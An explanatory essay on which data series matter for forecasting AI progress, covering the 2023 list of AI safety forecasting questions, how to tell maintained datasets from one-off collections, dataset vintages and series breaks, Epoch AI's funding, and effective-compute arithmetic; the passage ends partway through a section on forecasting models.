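# Collecting Data on AI Progress: Which Series Matter for Forecasting and How to Maintain Them

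## The 2023 proposal and the terms needed to follow it

Data on AI progress are repeated measurements of what goes into AI systems and what comes out, such as the computation used to build a system, chip prices, test scores, the number of AI firms and the money they raise, and researchers' opinions. Forecasters need past measurements to see how fast a quantity has changed, and a new measurement on the date they forecast for to check whether the forecast came true.

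Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that funds work on AI safety, wanted more accurate models of future AI progress and paid four researchers to list the questions it should be asking. The resulting paper, *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech, Yagudin and colleagues, December 2023), contains several hundred questions, on topics from the price of chips to the odds of a treaty between the US and China, each rated one to three stars for importance. Most of the three-star questions also have one or more tags for the kind of work that might answer them.

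| Tag | Meaning | Example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| FT, forecasting tournament | A contest in which many people give probabilities and the organisers score them against the outcome | The year in which 10 cities first have driverless taxis for hire |
| FE, Fermi estimate | A rough figure built up from a few quantities that one can guess | The number of working GPUs (the chips on which most AI runs) in the world today |
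| RP, research project | A question that needs longer study, for instance at a think tank | Whether a better way to assess AI models than question-and-answer tests will exist by 2029 |
| UF, unresolvable | A question with the shape of a forecast whose answer may be impossible, or too laborious, to check | What the US government will spend in total on training AI models between 2024 and 2040 |
| DG, data gathering | A number that somebody should go out and collect | The year by which at least 15% of new US patents are for designs generated primarily by AI |

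Mathers and colleagues concede that the line between FT and UF is fairly arbitrary. Metaculus, a forecasting website that requires explicit wording, would accept fewer of the questions, and Manifold Markets, a betting site with looser standards, would accept more. Metaculus later turned some of the list into live questions.

### What the data-gathering tag covers

For the DG questions, the authors had in mind data gathering "in the style of Our World In Data", and they suggested commissioning Our World in Data itself, Epoch or AI Impacts to do it. Epoch (now Epoch AI) is a research institute that, among other things, estimates how much computation went into AI models. AI Impacts is a research group best known for its surveys of machine-learning researchers.

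Only four questions have the tag. One is the patent question in the table. The authors included it because a rising share would be an early sign that AI might design dangerous technology, and also a sign that AI is useful across many industries. Another is how many papers from Chinese organisations Western researchers would rate 9 or 10 out of 10 as contributions to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The raters would not know who wrote the papers. The other two are about nanotechnology. The first is what share of well-cited US academics in the field would give at least a 70% chance that Eric Drexler's idea of machines that position individual atoms will eventually prove right, and the second is how much that share will have changed by 2030, 2040 or 2050.

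None of these numbers is available to download. Granted patents do not come with a measured AI share, so someone would have to define "generated primarily via AI", draw a sample of patents, and apply the same test to a new sample each year. The other three numbers require surveying people. For the nanotechnology pair, the first survey cannot wait, because the change to 2030 is the difference between two surveys and the first cannot be run retrospectively.

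It is a strange selection all the same. Computation, chip prices and test scores are missing from it, although forecasts of AI lean on them constantly. A better guide to what the authors wanted is an essay that one of the four had published a month earlier. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that the field needed more systematic datasets and named the candidates:

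- the computation needed for equal performance at tasks such as chess, image classification or weather prediction
- the price of computation
- the size of models
- the number of AI companies and their valuations
- the number of organisations that have trained a model close to the largest in size
- scores on tests of capability
- the answers to the AI Impacts survey over the years
- funding for AI safety

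He added some "very noisy proxies", including machine-learning papers, mentions in political speeches, PhD students and patents. He acknowledged that some of these datasets already existed and that Epoch was doing good work on them, but he complained that the data were not collected regularly or presented in a common way.

Our World in Data is a free online publication of charts and datasets on large global problems such as poverty, disease and energy use. Its staff mostly take figures from the original providers, standardize them, document their sources and publish them for anyone to reuse. Such a project could present a count of AI-designed patents very well once a provider existed, but it is less obviously the right body to read the patents and produce the count.

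Our World in Data also did not plan to move into forecasting. In an online exchange, someone described Epoch as something like an "OWID for AI forecasting" and asked whether Our World in Data might develop its own forecasting expertise. Its head of data at the time answered that many of his colleagues saw forecasting as a promising tool, but others had reservations, mainly because forecasting sites often show a number without explaining the reasoning behind it. He wrote that publishing forecasts would be a risky step outside the team's core expertise, and that readers came to the site for a synthesis of existing knowledge. But the team had worked with Metaculus and the forecasting firm Good Judgment on projects in which forecasters predicted the future course of its charts. In that arrangement, one organisation maintains the series and another runs the forecasts, which is close to what the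 2023 list proposed.

### The vocabulary

In this field, a *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its *parameters*. *Training* is the process of setting those numbers. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. A *training run* is one complete instance of this process. The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, though some people use it loosely for the amount of computation in the training run.

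The unit of computation is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation. Mathers and colleagues define it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, regardless of how many bits the computer uses to store each number. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip performs per second.

Sempere points out that chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step, and that people disagree on whether to count this as one operation or two. The definition above counts it as two. He also asks which precision a FLOP refers to, which the phrase "whatever their size" doesn't settle for speeds. A modern AI chip does many more 8-bit operations per second than 64-bit ones, so it has several FLOP/s values, and anyone who quotes one has to include the precision.

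Because these quantities grow so fast, forecasters count in *orders of magnitude*, or OOMs. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, and two are a factor of 100. The list's definition of a "leading lab", for example, requires the lab to have trained a model within two orders of magnitude of the largest.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models with one another and over time. MMLU, a benchmark that recurs throughout the list, is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

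A *series* is a set of values of one defined quantity at successive dates, measured so that they can be compared. How the quantity is defined can change the answer to a forecasting question. One question in the list is about the first year in which the revenues of AI companies reach 0.2%, 2% or 20% of US GDP. For reference, the proposal gives the combined revenues of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as about $638 billion, or 3% of GDP. By that count, revenues had passed two of the three thresholds before anyone could make a forecast. Counting only what these firms earned from AI products would give a far smaller figure and a different answer, and the question does not specify which count to use.

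A *resolution source* is the publication used to decide whether a forecast came true. Without one, even a question that looks simple can be hard to resolve. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sells" or "a restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide.

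### Questions that depend on a series

One question in the list, for which data already exist, is how many articles scientific and technical journals will publish in 2028, 2038 and 2048. According to Our World in Data, they published 1.75 million in 2008 and 2.55 million in 2018. A forecaster can see that the number grew by about 46% in ten years, can ask whether AI will speed up that growth, and knows where to look for the answer.

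Many of the other questions need the same support but lack the DG tag. The clearest case is the question about the number of FLOP in the largest training run at dates from January 2024 to January 2050. The authors sensibly advise forecasters to think in doublings over the current largest run, but this requires knowing the size of that run and how quickly earlier ones grew. A related question is when a developer will first train a model with 2, 4, 6 or 8 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute, so the baseline for that comparison is an outsider's estimate.

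The list also has two questions on hardware prices: how many FLOP/s per dollar Nvidia's most advanced chip will offer in 2025, and whether the trend in FLOP per dollar will break by 2030. Identifying a break requires knowing the earlier trend, which takes years of prices and speeds recorded on the same basis.

Progress in methods needs still more groundwork. The authors want to know how far the compute required for a fixed level of performance will fall, and they give a formula. Take a benchmark and the best performance anyone had reached on it by April 2023. Let C₁ be the compute needed to reach that level in April 2023, and C₂ the compute needed to reach the same level at a later date. Then

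number of halvings = log₂(C₁ / C₂)

If the task took 800 units of compute in 2023 and takes 100 in 2025, the ratio is 8 and the compute has halved three times. The forecast concerns the average number of halvings across all benchmarks in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection. Averaging halvings rather than raw ratios keeps one very large improvement from dominating the result. For example, if one benchmark has a ratio of 8 and another has not changed, the average is 1.5 halvings, a typical gain of about 2.8 times. To settle the question, someone must estimate C₁ and C₂ for each benchmark.

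Two further questions apply the idea to single tasks. One concerns 85% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The other concerns playing the board game Go at 9 dan, the top professional rank. This level is hard to define. Ratings on an online Go platform could define it, but the platform might close. Another option is to require a program to win half its games against an existing 9-dan program, but it might do so by exploiting that program's bugs. The proposal suggests that someone decide by eye instead.

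The list relies on Stanford University's yearly AI Index for the number of newly funded AI companies in eight countries. Those questions stay answerable as long as Stanford keeps counting companies the same way. The dependence is explicit for surveys. One question is what median probability machine-learning researchers will give to human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. It quotes the exact wording of the 2022 AI Impacts survey and is conditional on somebody running that survey again in 2025, 2028 or 2035.

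### The resolution council

Where Mathers and colleagues knew of no source that could resolve a question, they wrote in the placeholder "[resolution council]". A resolution council is a panel of people willing to study the matter when the date arrives and give their best estimate, against which the forecasts are then judged. They use a council for the largest training run, the average number of halvings, and the Chinese government's total spending on training AI between 2024 and 2040. For the spending question, they note that China's mix of state and private enterprise blurs what counts as government money, and that the government will probably not volunteer the figure.

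Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, had already introduced an AI Forecasting Resolution Council of researchers with technical expertise, along with a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions with spreadsheets of relevant data. Part of the case for such a panel is that some questions can't be answered from any dataset. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could learn to play Othello better than any human purely by playing against itself. The methods of 2020 are very plausibly good enough, but if nobody has built the program, then on a strict reading the forecast failed, for a reason unrelated to the state of AI. A panel can judge whether the technology would have allowed it.

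The drawback is that forecasters may start to predict the panel's opinions. The arrangement works well only if they find it easier to work out what will happen than to guess what the members will think, so the choice of members matters a lot. The length of members' terms is another difficulty, because the first call for volunteers to the earlier council set a term of about a year, while many of the 2023 questions run to 2050.

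For most of the measurable quantities, though, a council would still need data. Members who had to name the largest training run as of January 2030 would presumably start with whatever compute dataset existed, and without one they would be guessing like everyone else. The proposal comes close to saying this about a much harder question, the risk of extinction from training runs far larger than GPT-4's, where it notes that the council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". The rules for another question make the dependence on data explicit. That question is when robustness will reach 95% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand inputs altered to fool them. If RobustBench stops being maintained, the answer becomes the council's best guess.

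## How a maintained dataset differs from a one-off collection, and how to run one

The RobustBench rule works only if someone can tell when upkeep has stopped. That can be hard, because an abandoned dataset usually stays online and looks the same as it did when it was last updated.

A *maintained dataset* has a stated inclusion rule, a responsible owner, regular updates and a record of its changes. A *one-off collection* is data gathered once, usually for a paper or report, with no commitment to update it. One-off collections are sometimes more accurate, because the people who make them can spend months on a single set of values. But they give a forecaster only a past trend, with no new measurement when the forecast comes due.

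A reader can usually tell the two apart in a few minutes with these tests:

| Test | What passes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rule | A written test that two people would apply to the same case with the same result | A count rises because the collector's taste has changed |
| Named owner | A person or organisation that answers for errors and gives a contact address | Reports of mistakes go nowhere |
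| Update date | The date of the newest data, and the date of the next update | An old value looks current |
| Changelog | A dated list of changes to values, definitions and methods | A correction looks like a change in the world |
| Archived vintages | Dated copies of the whole dataset that stay available | Nobody can reconstruct what a forecaster knew at the time |
| Open licence | Permission for others to copy, republish and continue the data | The series ends when its owner loses interest |
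| Money for upkeep | Funding or paid staff beyond the first publication | Updates stop when the author gets busy |

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) does well on most of these. It has written rules for several subsets. For instance, a large-scale model is one whose training took at least 10²³ FLOP, and a frontier model is one that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. The documentation includes a changelog and a contact address, Epoch updates the downloadable file daily, and anyone may reuse the data if they credit the source. The database is weakest on vintages, because the download address leads to the current file. Anyone who will want today's version next year should save a copy.

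A dataset can fail one of the tests and still be useful. Someone who wants only the current value doesn't need old copies, and a changelog matters more than daily updates for fitting a ten-year trend.

### Annual reports and live leaderboards

Stanford's AI Index is harder to classify. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition of a yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), with chapters ranging from research and development to public opinion. The Index has a clear owner and a regular schedule. Each edition is a finished document, so each year's vintage is preserved without extra archiving work.

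Each edition of the AI Index contains many charts, and some of the data come from other organisations. Epoch AI (2026), in a report on its own work in 2025, names the AI Index among its paying clients and quotes Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, as saying that his colleagues at the AI Index use Epoch's material extensively. The tests therefore have to be applied to each chart separately. A chart is a maintained series if it returns in every edition with the same definition and the same provider. A survey that somebody ran once is a one-off collection, even if its chart appears in a report that has had many editions.

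A forecaster working on the 2023 list's questions about newly funded AI companies should compare the AI Index's figure for one past year across several editions. If the count for 2022 differs between the 2024 and 2026 editions, someone has revised the data or changed the definition, and the forecaster needs to know which. Because the Index comes out once a year, the forecaster may also have to wait until the following spring for the answer to a question that closes in June.

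A live leaderboard can be current to the hour, but many show only the present ranking. When the operators fix a scoring error, every score may change at once, and the old scores disappear. A reader can work out from the page what the best score was last March only if each entry has a date and the operators never delete or rescore anything. If the licence allows it, a simple script that saves the table once a week turns somebody else's leaderboard into a series.

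### What became of earlier efforts

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation, started AI Progress Measurement, a public notebook of results from the machine-learning literature. Its creators, Eckersley and Nasser, merged seven earlier collections, including Katja Grace's work on algorithmic progress and the Swedish Computer Chess Association's history of chess programs. They let anyone propose additions and hoped the project would become a self-sustaining community effort backed by a coalition of organisations. When people asked why a dataset was missing, they replied, "There are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!"

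The notebook had a sensible structure and open data, but no money or paid staff committed to maintaining it. Its instructions for contributors still treat version 2.1 of the plotting library Matplotlib, which came out in October 2017, as a future release.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, a blog post of May 2018, was an influential one-off collection. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of a small set of well-known models and found that the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI added older models in 2019 but did not turn the analysis into a regular series. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which uses Epoch's database, reports a slower pace, with compute doubling about every six months since 2010. Over six years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 2.4 million, and doubling every six months by about 4,100.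 Part of this gap arises because OpenAI looked at the largest runs, while the later trend line covers all notable models. But a forecaster with only the 2018 post could not have checked whether the pace was holding.

A more modest example is *Collection of Data on AI Progress as of 2022* (2022), a personal web page that gathers charts on model size, benchmarks, hardware and training costs. The largest model in its charts is Google's PaLM. Several headings, including the number of AI papers by field and attendance at conferences, have only a placeholder instead of data, and one of the author's predictions is unfinished ("GDP will rise ____"). Papers were also among Sempere's noisy proxies, which suggests that these series are easier to propose than to compile. Unlike many abandoned datasets, the page has the year in its title, so readers can tell that the data isn't current.

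Papers with Code did better on the tests than any of these, but it still closed. It was a free website, owned by Meta, that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked their results on leaderboards, one for each combination of task, dataset and metric. According to Coursera, one of the site's creators counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards early on, and the site shut down in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), published by a would-be replacement, gives the same month and adds that the old address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

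The original Papers with Code leaderboards are gone, but their data survive in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds about 2,250 rows of evaluation tables and 300,000 links between papers and code. Papers with Code had offered its whole dataset, including the evaluation tables behind the leaderboards, as downloadable files under a licence that allowed copying. In 2026 a Hugging Face employee relaunched the site at a very similar address. Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) describes leaderboards that can rank models by several metrics and accept results from blog posts as well as papers.

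Several questions in the 2023 list name Papers with Code leaderboards as their resolution source. Whether they can still be settled depends mostly on the date they ask about. The archived tables can settle a question about the best score on a benchmark at the start of 2025, as long as somebody entered the winning result before the site closed. The same question for 2028 no longer has a resolution source. For a question about the first year in which any model passes a threshold, an archived result above the threshold is probably enough, although an earlier paper that nobody entered could move the date. If the archive has no such result, the question stays open and needs another source.

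The relaunched site could take over as the resolution source, but the people running the questions should decide this before anyone knows which answer the new site would give. Otherwise the decision falls to a resolution council. A ranking by accuracy was never enough to resolve the list's question about the compute needed to reach 85% accuracy on ImageNet, which also requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

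### One chart as a test of upkeep

Our World in Data publishes a chart of how much GPU computing speed a dollar buys. It is a good case for the tests because dated copies of it survive in Our World in Data's chart archive, a separate site that keeps each copy unchanged so that people can cite it.

As of September 2025, Our World in Data had last updated *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2024) in July 2024 and had scheduled the next update for October 2025. That update came on time, and *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) lists the next one for October 2026.

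| Copy of the chart | "Last updated" | Epoch data retrieved | Next update due |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 11 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | October 2025 |
| November 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 10 October 2025 | October 2026 |
| March 2026 | 10 October 2025 | 27 February 2026 | October 2026 |

By 17 November 2026, the October update had not appeared at the chart's address, which led to *Scaling up*, a January 2025 Our World in Data article, instead of the chart. It is unclear whether Our World in Data retired the chart, moved it or misdirected the link by accident. The article's only sentence on the subject says that speed per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, citing a 2022 Epoch study. A reader who followed an old link to get the latest figure would therefore have found a four-year-old estimate.

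The archived copies also differ in ways that the "last updated" date does not reflect. In October 2025, Our World in Data described the chart as covering chips that had trained notable AI models or that manufacturers had designed for machine learning. By 10 November, the description had replaced "notable AI models" with models with over 1 billion parameters, and the page did not mention the change. According to the March copy, staff fetched new data from Epoch in February 2026, and again the "last updated" date stayed the same. The processing notes under the chart are about adjusting AI investment for inflation and evidently came from a different chart.

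Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025), the machine-readable description of the chart after the February refresh, lists 51 chips, the newest from December 2023. This gap is a larger problem for forecasters, because a chart with no chips from 2024 or 2025 can't settle the 2023 list's question about Nvidia's most advanced chip in 2025, however recently somebody fetched the data. A forecaster could instead use the provider's own dataset, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, which has a changelog and a file that Epoch refreshes daily.

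Our World in Data maintains its charts of AI models much better. In *Scaling up* it promised monthly updates of training compute, training data and parameters. Its *Notable AI models* page has data from 26 November 2026, with the next update due in January 2027. Its *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2025) has data from the same day and a warning that the count for 2026 is incomplete. Yet both pages give 12 March 2025 as the date of the last update, which seems to mark the version of Our World in Data's processing rather than the age of the data. The retrieval date and the date of the newest data point are therefore better signs of whether a chart is current.

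### Vintages and series breaks

A *vintage* is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later corrections. Our World in Data automatically compares successive vintages of the data it imports. Its *data-diff* (2026) compares Epoch's data from 19 August 2026 with the data from 30 August. In those eleven days, Epoch added three notable models, removed one (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813) and reclassified another, Qwen 3.8 Max, from a language model to a model that works in several domains.

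One of the additions was LongCat-2.0, a Chinese model released on 29 June, which raised the count of large-scale Chinese models for 2026 from nine to ten. Anyone who settled a question about that count on 19 August would have reached a different answer than someone who waited until the 30th, even though the model was already out on both dates. The trend line for training compute since 2010 changed much less. It ended about 0.6% higher in the newer vintage, and its slope still rounded to 4.3 times a year. So the choice of vintage matters most for counts in recent years and much less for growth rates over a decade or more.

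Testing a forecasting method on the past requires vintages, which are copies of the dataset as it stood on earlier dates. To find out how well a method would have done in January 2024, a tester needs the vintage available that month. If the tester instead downloads today's file and deletes the rows after January 2024, the test will use corrections and entries for older models that were added later.

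Testing a forecasting method on today's version of a dataset usually makes the method look better than it is. Some early estimates of training compute are rough guesses, and Epoch revises them as better information appears, so the corrected data contain knowledge from after the forecast date. The choice of which models to include has a similar but less obvious effect. One reason Epoch may count a model as notable is that researchers have cited it often, and citations take years to accumulate. Today's list of models from 2019 therefore favours those that turned out to matter, and a method tested on it may seem to have identified the important line of research because the list was compiled after the result was known.

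Past classifications can change even when the rule behind them stays fixed. If Epoch's staff find a large model from 2023 that they had missed, another model from that period may drop to eleventh place and no longer count as a frontier model, even though its own entry was correct.

A question also needs to specify which vintage determines its outcome, such as the first one at least 90 days after the closing date. The delay gives the collectors time to find late entries, and fixing the vintage prevents revisions made years later from changing the result.

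A *series break* is a change of definition, coverage or method that makes earlier values not comparable with later ones. The GPU chart had one in October 2025, when Our World in Data replaced a list of 53 chips from 2008 to 2023 with Epoch's larger hardware database. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has revised its past measurements, and the US Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question about firms' use of AI.

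The best way to handle a break in a series is to measure the quantity with both the old and new methods for a while. If the old method gives 40 for 2025 and the new one gives 50, a user can multiply the older values by 50/40 and join the two parts. This assumes that the two methods differ by the same proportion every year, which the user can check only with more than one year of overlap.

Growth in coverage can cause an unannounced break in a series. Epoch AI had just over 180 large-scale models when it launched its data hub and 527 by 30 August 2026. Some of the new entries are models released since the launch, and others are presumably older models that the staff had not yet found, so dividing one total by the other would mix the growth of AI with the growth of the collection. Counting models by publication date within a single vintage of the dataset is safer, though the last few months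 will be incomplete.

### Building and running a dataset

The first step is to define the unit by deciding what one row stands for and exactly what number belongs in it. Epoch's definition of training compute, which Our World in Data reprints, covers both initial training and later fine-tuning. Epoch counts a multiply-and-add as two FLOP and weights operations of every precision equally, which answers both of Sempere's questions about the FLOP. Another collector might reasonably choose otherwise, but they need to write the choice down before collecting anything, because changing it later means going through every entry again.

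Next comes the search for candidates. Epoch takes suggestions from readers and also records models that turn up in its other research, for instance on AI in biology. Any search will miss things, and there is a simple way to estimate how many. Two people search separately. If one finds n₁ models, the other finds n₂, and m models are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If one list has 80 models, the other has 60 and 48 are on both, the estimated total is 100, of which the two lists together contain 92. The true total is likely to be higher, because the formula assumes that the searches are independent, but both people find the famous models and miss the same obscure ones.

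Each value then goes into the dataset with a source precise enough for a stranger to find the number again. Eckersley and Nasser had useful rules for their notebook. Each data point was the result of one algorithm on one metric. If a paper went through several revisions with the same result, contributors used the date of the first, since otherwise progress would appear to have come later than it did. Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not checked this carefully for about the first 100 data points. They cited the exact revision of the paper for the entries they had checked, so that anyone could identify the rest and check them.

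Many values will be missing because developers do not publish them. For training compute, Epoch prefers to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. If it lacks those details, it can estimate compute from the number of chips and the training time, which requires an assumption about how busy the chips were. It can also use the cost of training, or compare the model's benchmark scores with those of other models. The dataset should record the method next to each value. Our World in Data uses that field to colour its chart, and labels a value as reported if the developer published it and as an Epoch estimate otherwise. The second label also covers a few models for which Epoch has not yet recorded a method. Unknown cases like these should have their own category.

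Epoch also attaches a confidence label to each entry, and each label stands for a 90% interval:

- Confident: within a factor of about 3. Epoch would use this if a laboratory disclosed the number of chips and the length of the run in a technical paper.
- Likely: within a factor of 10, for example when the number of chips comes from a detailed leak or a podcast.
- Speculative: within a factor of about 31, for example when the estimate rests on models with similar abilities.

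For an entry of 10²⁵ FLOP, "speculative" means a range from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is wide enough to change which model was the largest in a given year. A single label covers compute, parameters and training data, and it reflects the most uncertain of the three, so a model with a published parameter count can still have a low-confidence label.

In an audit, someone who did not enter the data rechecks a random sample of entries. If the auditor checks n entries and finds no errors, the error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, after 60 entries with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5%, or about 50 wrong entries in a dataset of 1,000. A random sample is also likely to miss the few entries that matter most to forecasters, so someone should check every model near the top of the ranking, where a single wrong value can change the answer to "how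 large is the largest training run?"

The collector then publishes the data with a version number and keeps the old version available. Each correction should list the old value, the new value, the date and the reason. The reason matters because a user comparing the two August vintages can see that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 disappeared, but not whether it was a duplicate, a mistake or excluded by the inclusion rule.

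Collectors now use language models for some of the reading. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face, posting as nielz_r in *Reviving Papers with Code*, described using AI agents to go through large numbers of papers and build leaderboards. He was then checking the results himself and had included only high-impact papers he knew to be state of the art. Checking is now the slow part. A collector can speed it up by having the program return the table cell or sentence each value came from, so that a person can confirm it in seconds. It also helps to run two different models and first check the entries where they disagree. Even when the models agree, they may both have misread the same ambiguous table, so the collector should also keep some papers that a person has coded by hand and measure the error rate on those.

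### What upkeep costs, and who pays

Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before, and had 21 full-time staff. The databases cost only part of that, because the same staff also built benchmarks, evaluated models, wrote reports and a newsletter, and recorded podcasts. A single, narrowly defined series might need only part of one person's time. But somebody has to pay for that time every year, and grants for new research may not cover it.

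Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025 from donors and collaborators and carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Some clients make the models that Epoch measures. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. Google DeepMind commissioned a report on AI in 2030 and a joint paper on combining benchmark scores, which helped Epoch launch its Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind and xAI also paid for evaluations of their own models' mathematical ability.

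This gives Epoch a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reports on. OpenAI had also funded the first FrontierMath problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them learned of its role only afterwards. Epoch became an independent non-profit with its own board in early 2025, and it now publishes details of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. Readers can use these disclosures to decide where to look for bias, but not to find out which projects Epoch might have avoided. The risk of bias is smaller for the model database than for the evaluations, because outsiders can redo an estimate of training compute from the sources in the database but can't rerun a test whose problems are mostly private.

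Dependence on a single provider may be the bigger risk for forecasters. Our World in Data takes its figures on AI models and chips from Epoch, and the AI Index uses Epoch's work extensively. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says Epoch's reports have been a frequent source of numbers for its analysis of AI timelines. If all three give the same growth rate, a forecaster still has only one measurement. An error at Epoch would spread to all of them, and all of them would lose a source if Epoch stopped collecting data.

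Epoch, for example, plans to concentrate in 2026 on the very frontier of AI, especially the leading organisations, and to pay less attention to other models. That is a sensible use of limited staff, and it should not harm the series on the largest training runs. But the count of all large-scale models may become less complete, because its threshold of 10²³ FLOP is now far below the frontier. LongCat-2.0 took about 100 times as much compute to train. If the count for 2026 is lower than expected, fewer developers may have trained such models, or Epoch may have searched for them less thoroughly. The inclusion rule will be the same, so a forecaster who checks only the definition will miss the change in coverage.

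## How forecasts use data and which series that makes worth collecting

Whether a gap in coverage like this matters depends on how forecasters use the series. Many fit a growth rate to past values and extrapolate it. A popular series for this is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on its 2026 revision. Extrapolation needs a long run of comparable values, which single benchmarks rarely provide. Models master each test so quickly that people keep replacing it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable, as Second Thoughts' 2025 blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

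A series can also supply a parameter, a number that a forecaster puts into a model before running it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, gives each AI model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, told Epoch AI that his team had used the ECI to work out how fast software was improving. The team then put that rate into its own forecasting model. A few years of data are enough to estimate such a rate, but any error in it carries through to the forecast.

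To settle a forecast, people need to agree beforehand on which series to judge it by. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened and estimated that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated that uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up people's work) had reached only 17% of the prediction. A reply on the same page as the objection pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. All of these figures can be right at once, so the verdict on *AI 2027* depends heavily on how much weight each series gets.

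Forecasters also use data for early warning, to notice a change before it shows in the trend line. Epoch tracks large data centres under construction through satellite images and permits, which gives some notice of the computing power that developers will have later. But early signals usually rest on few observations. METR's first report on time horizons mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. Its later revision did find much faster growth.

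Other apparent accelerations come from a change in the mix of companies that make up a total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. As Anthropic's share rises, the total grows faster even if neither company does.

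### Effective compute

One piece of arithmetic connects the main input series:

effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is what a developer pays for the computation in a training run. Compute per dollar is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Multiplying the two gives the training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance since a chosen base year.

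Chip datasets usually give FLOP/s per dollar. To convert this into FLOP per dollar, a forecaster multiplies by the number of seconds the chip will run over its life and by the fraction of its top speed that it achieves in practice.

Because the three factors multiply, so do their growth rates. Speed per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.3 times a year, according to an estimate cited by Our World in Data. If training compute grows 5 times a year, the remaining factor of 3.8 comes mostly from higher spending and partly from longer training runs. By contrast, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, looked at a longer period and a wider area. They calculated the total stock of computing power from US investment figures and found that its growth came almost entirely from falling prices.

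If training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year. If efficiency really grows 6 times a year, effective compute grows 30 times. After three years, the first estimate gives growth of 3,375 times and the second 27,000 times, which is eight times as much. By comparison, mistaking annual growth in compute per dollar of 1.3 times for 1.4 times would produce an error of about 25% over the same three years.

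The factor of eight matters most to a forecaster who wants the level of effective compute in a given year, and less to one who wants the date it reaches a given level. Effective compute reaches a thousand times today's level after about 2.5 years on the lower estimate and 2.0 years on the higher one, a difference of about six months.

A series matters more when the forecast is sensitive to it and nobody knows its value well. Forecasts are sensitive to compute per dollar, but chip prices and speeds are fairly easy to look up. Forecasts are also sensitive to algorithmic efficiency, which is poorly known. Sevilla (2024), in *Some open questions of AI forecasting*, also questions the formula's assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

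### What two forecasting models take in

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used this decomposition in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her model has four parameters: the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, the rate at which compute gets cheaper, and the most anyone would spend on a single training run. The forecast is the date when affordable compute exceeds the requirement.

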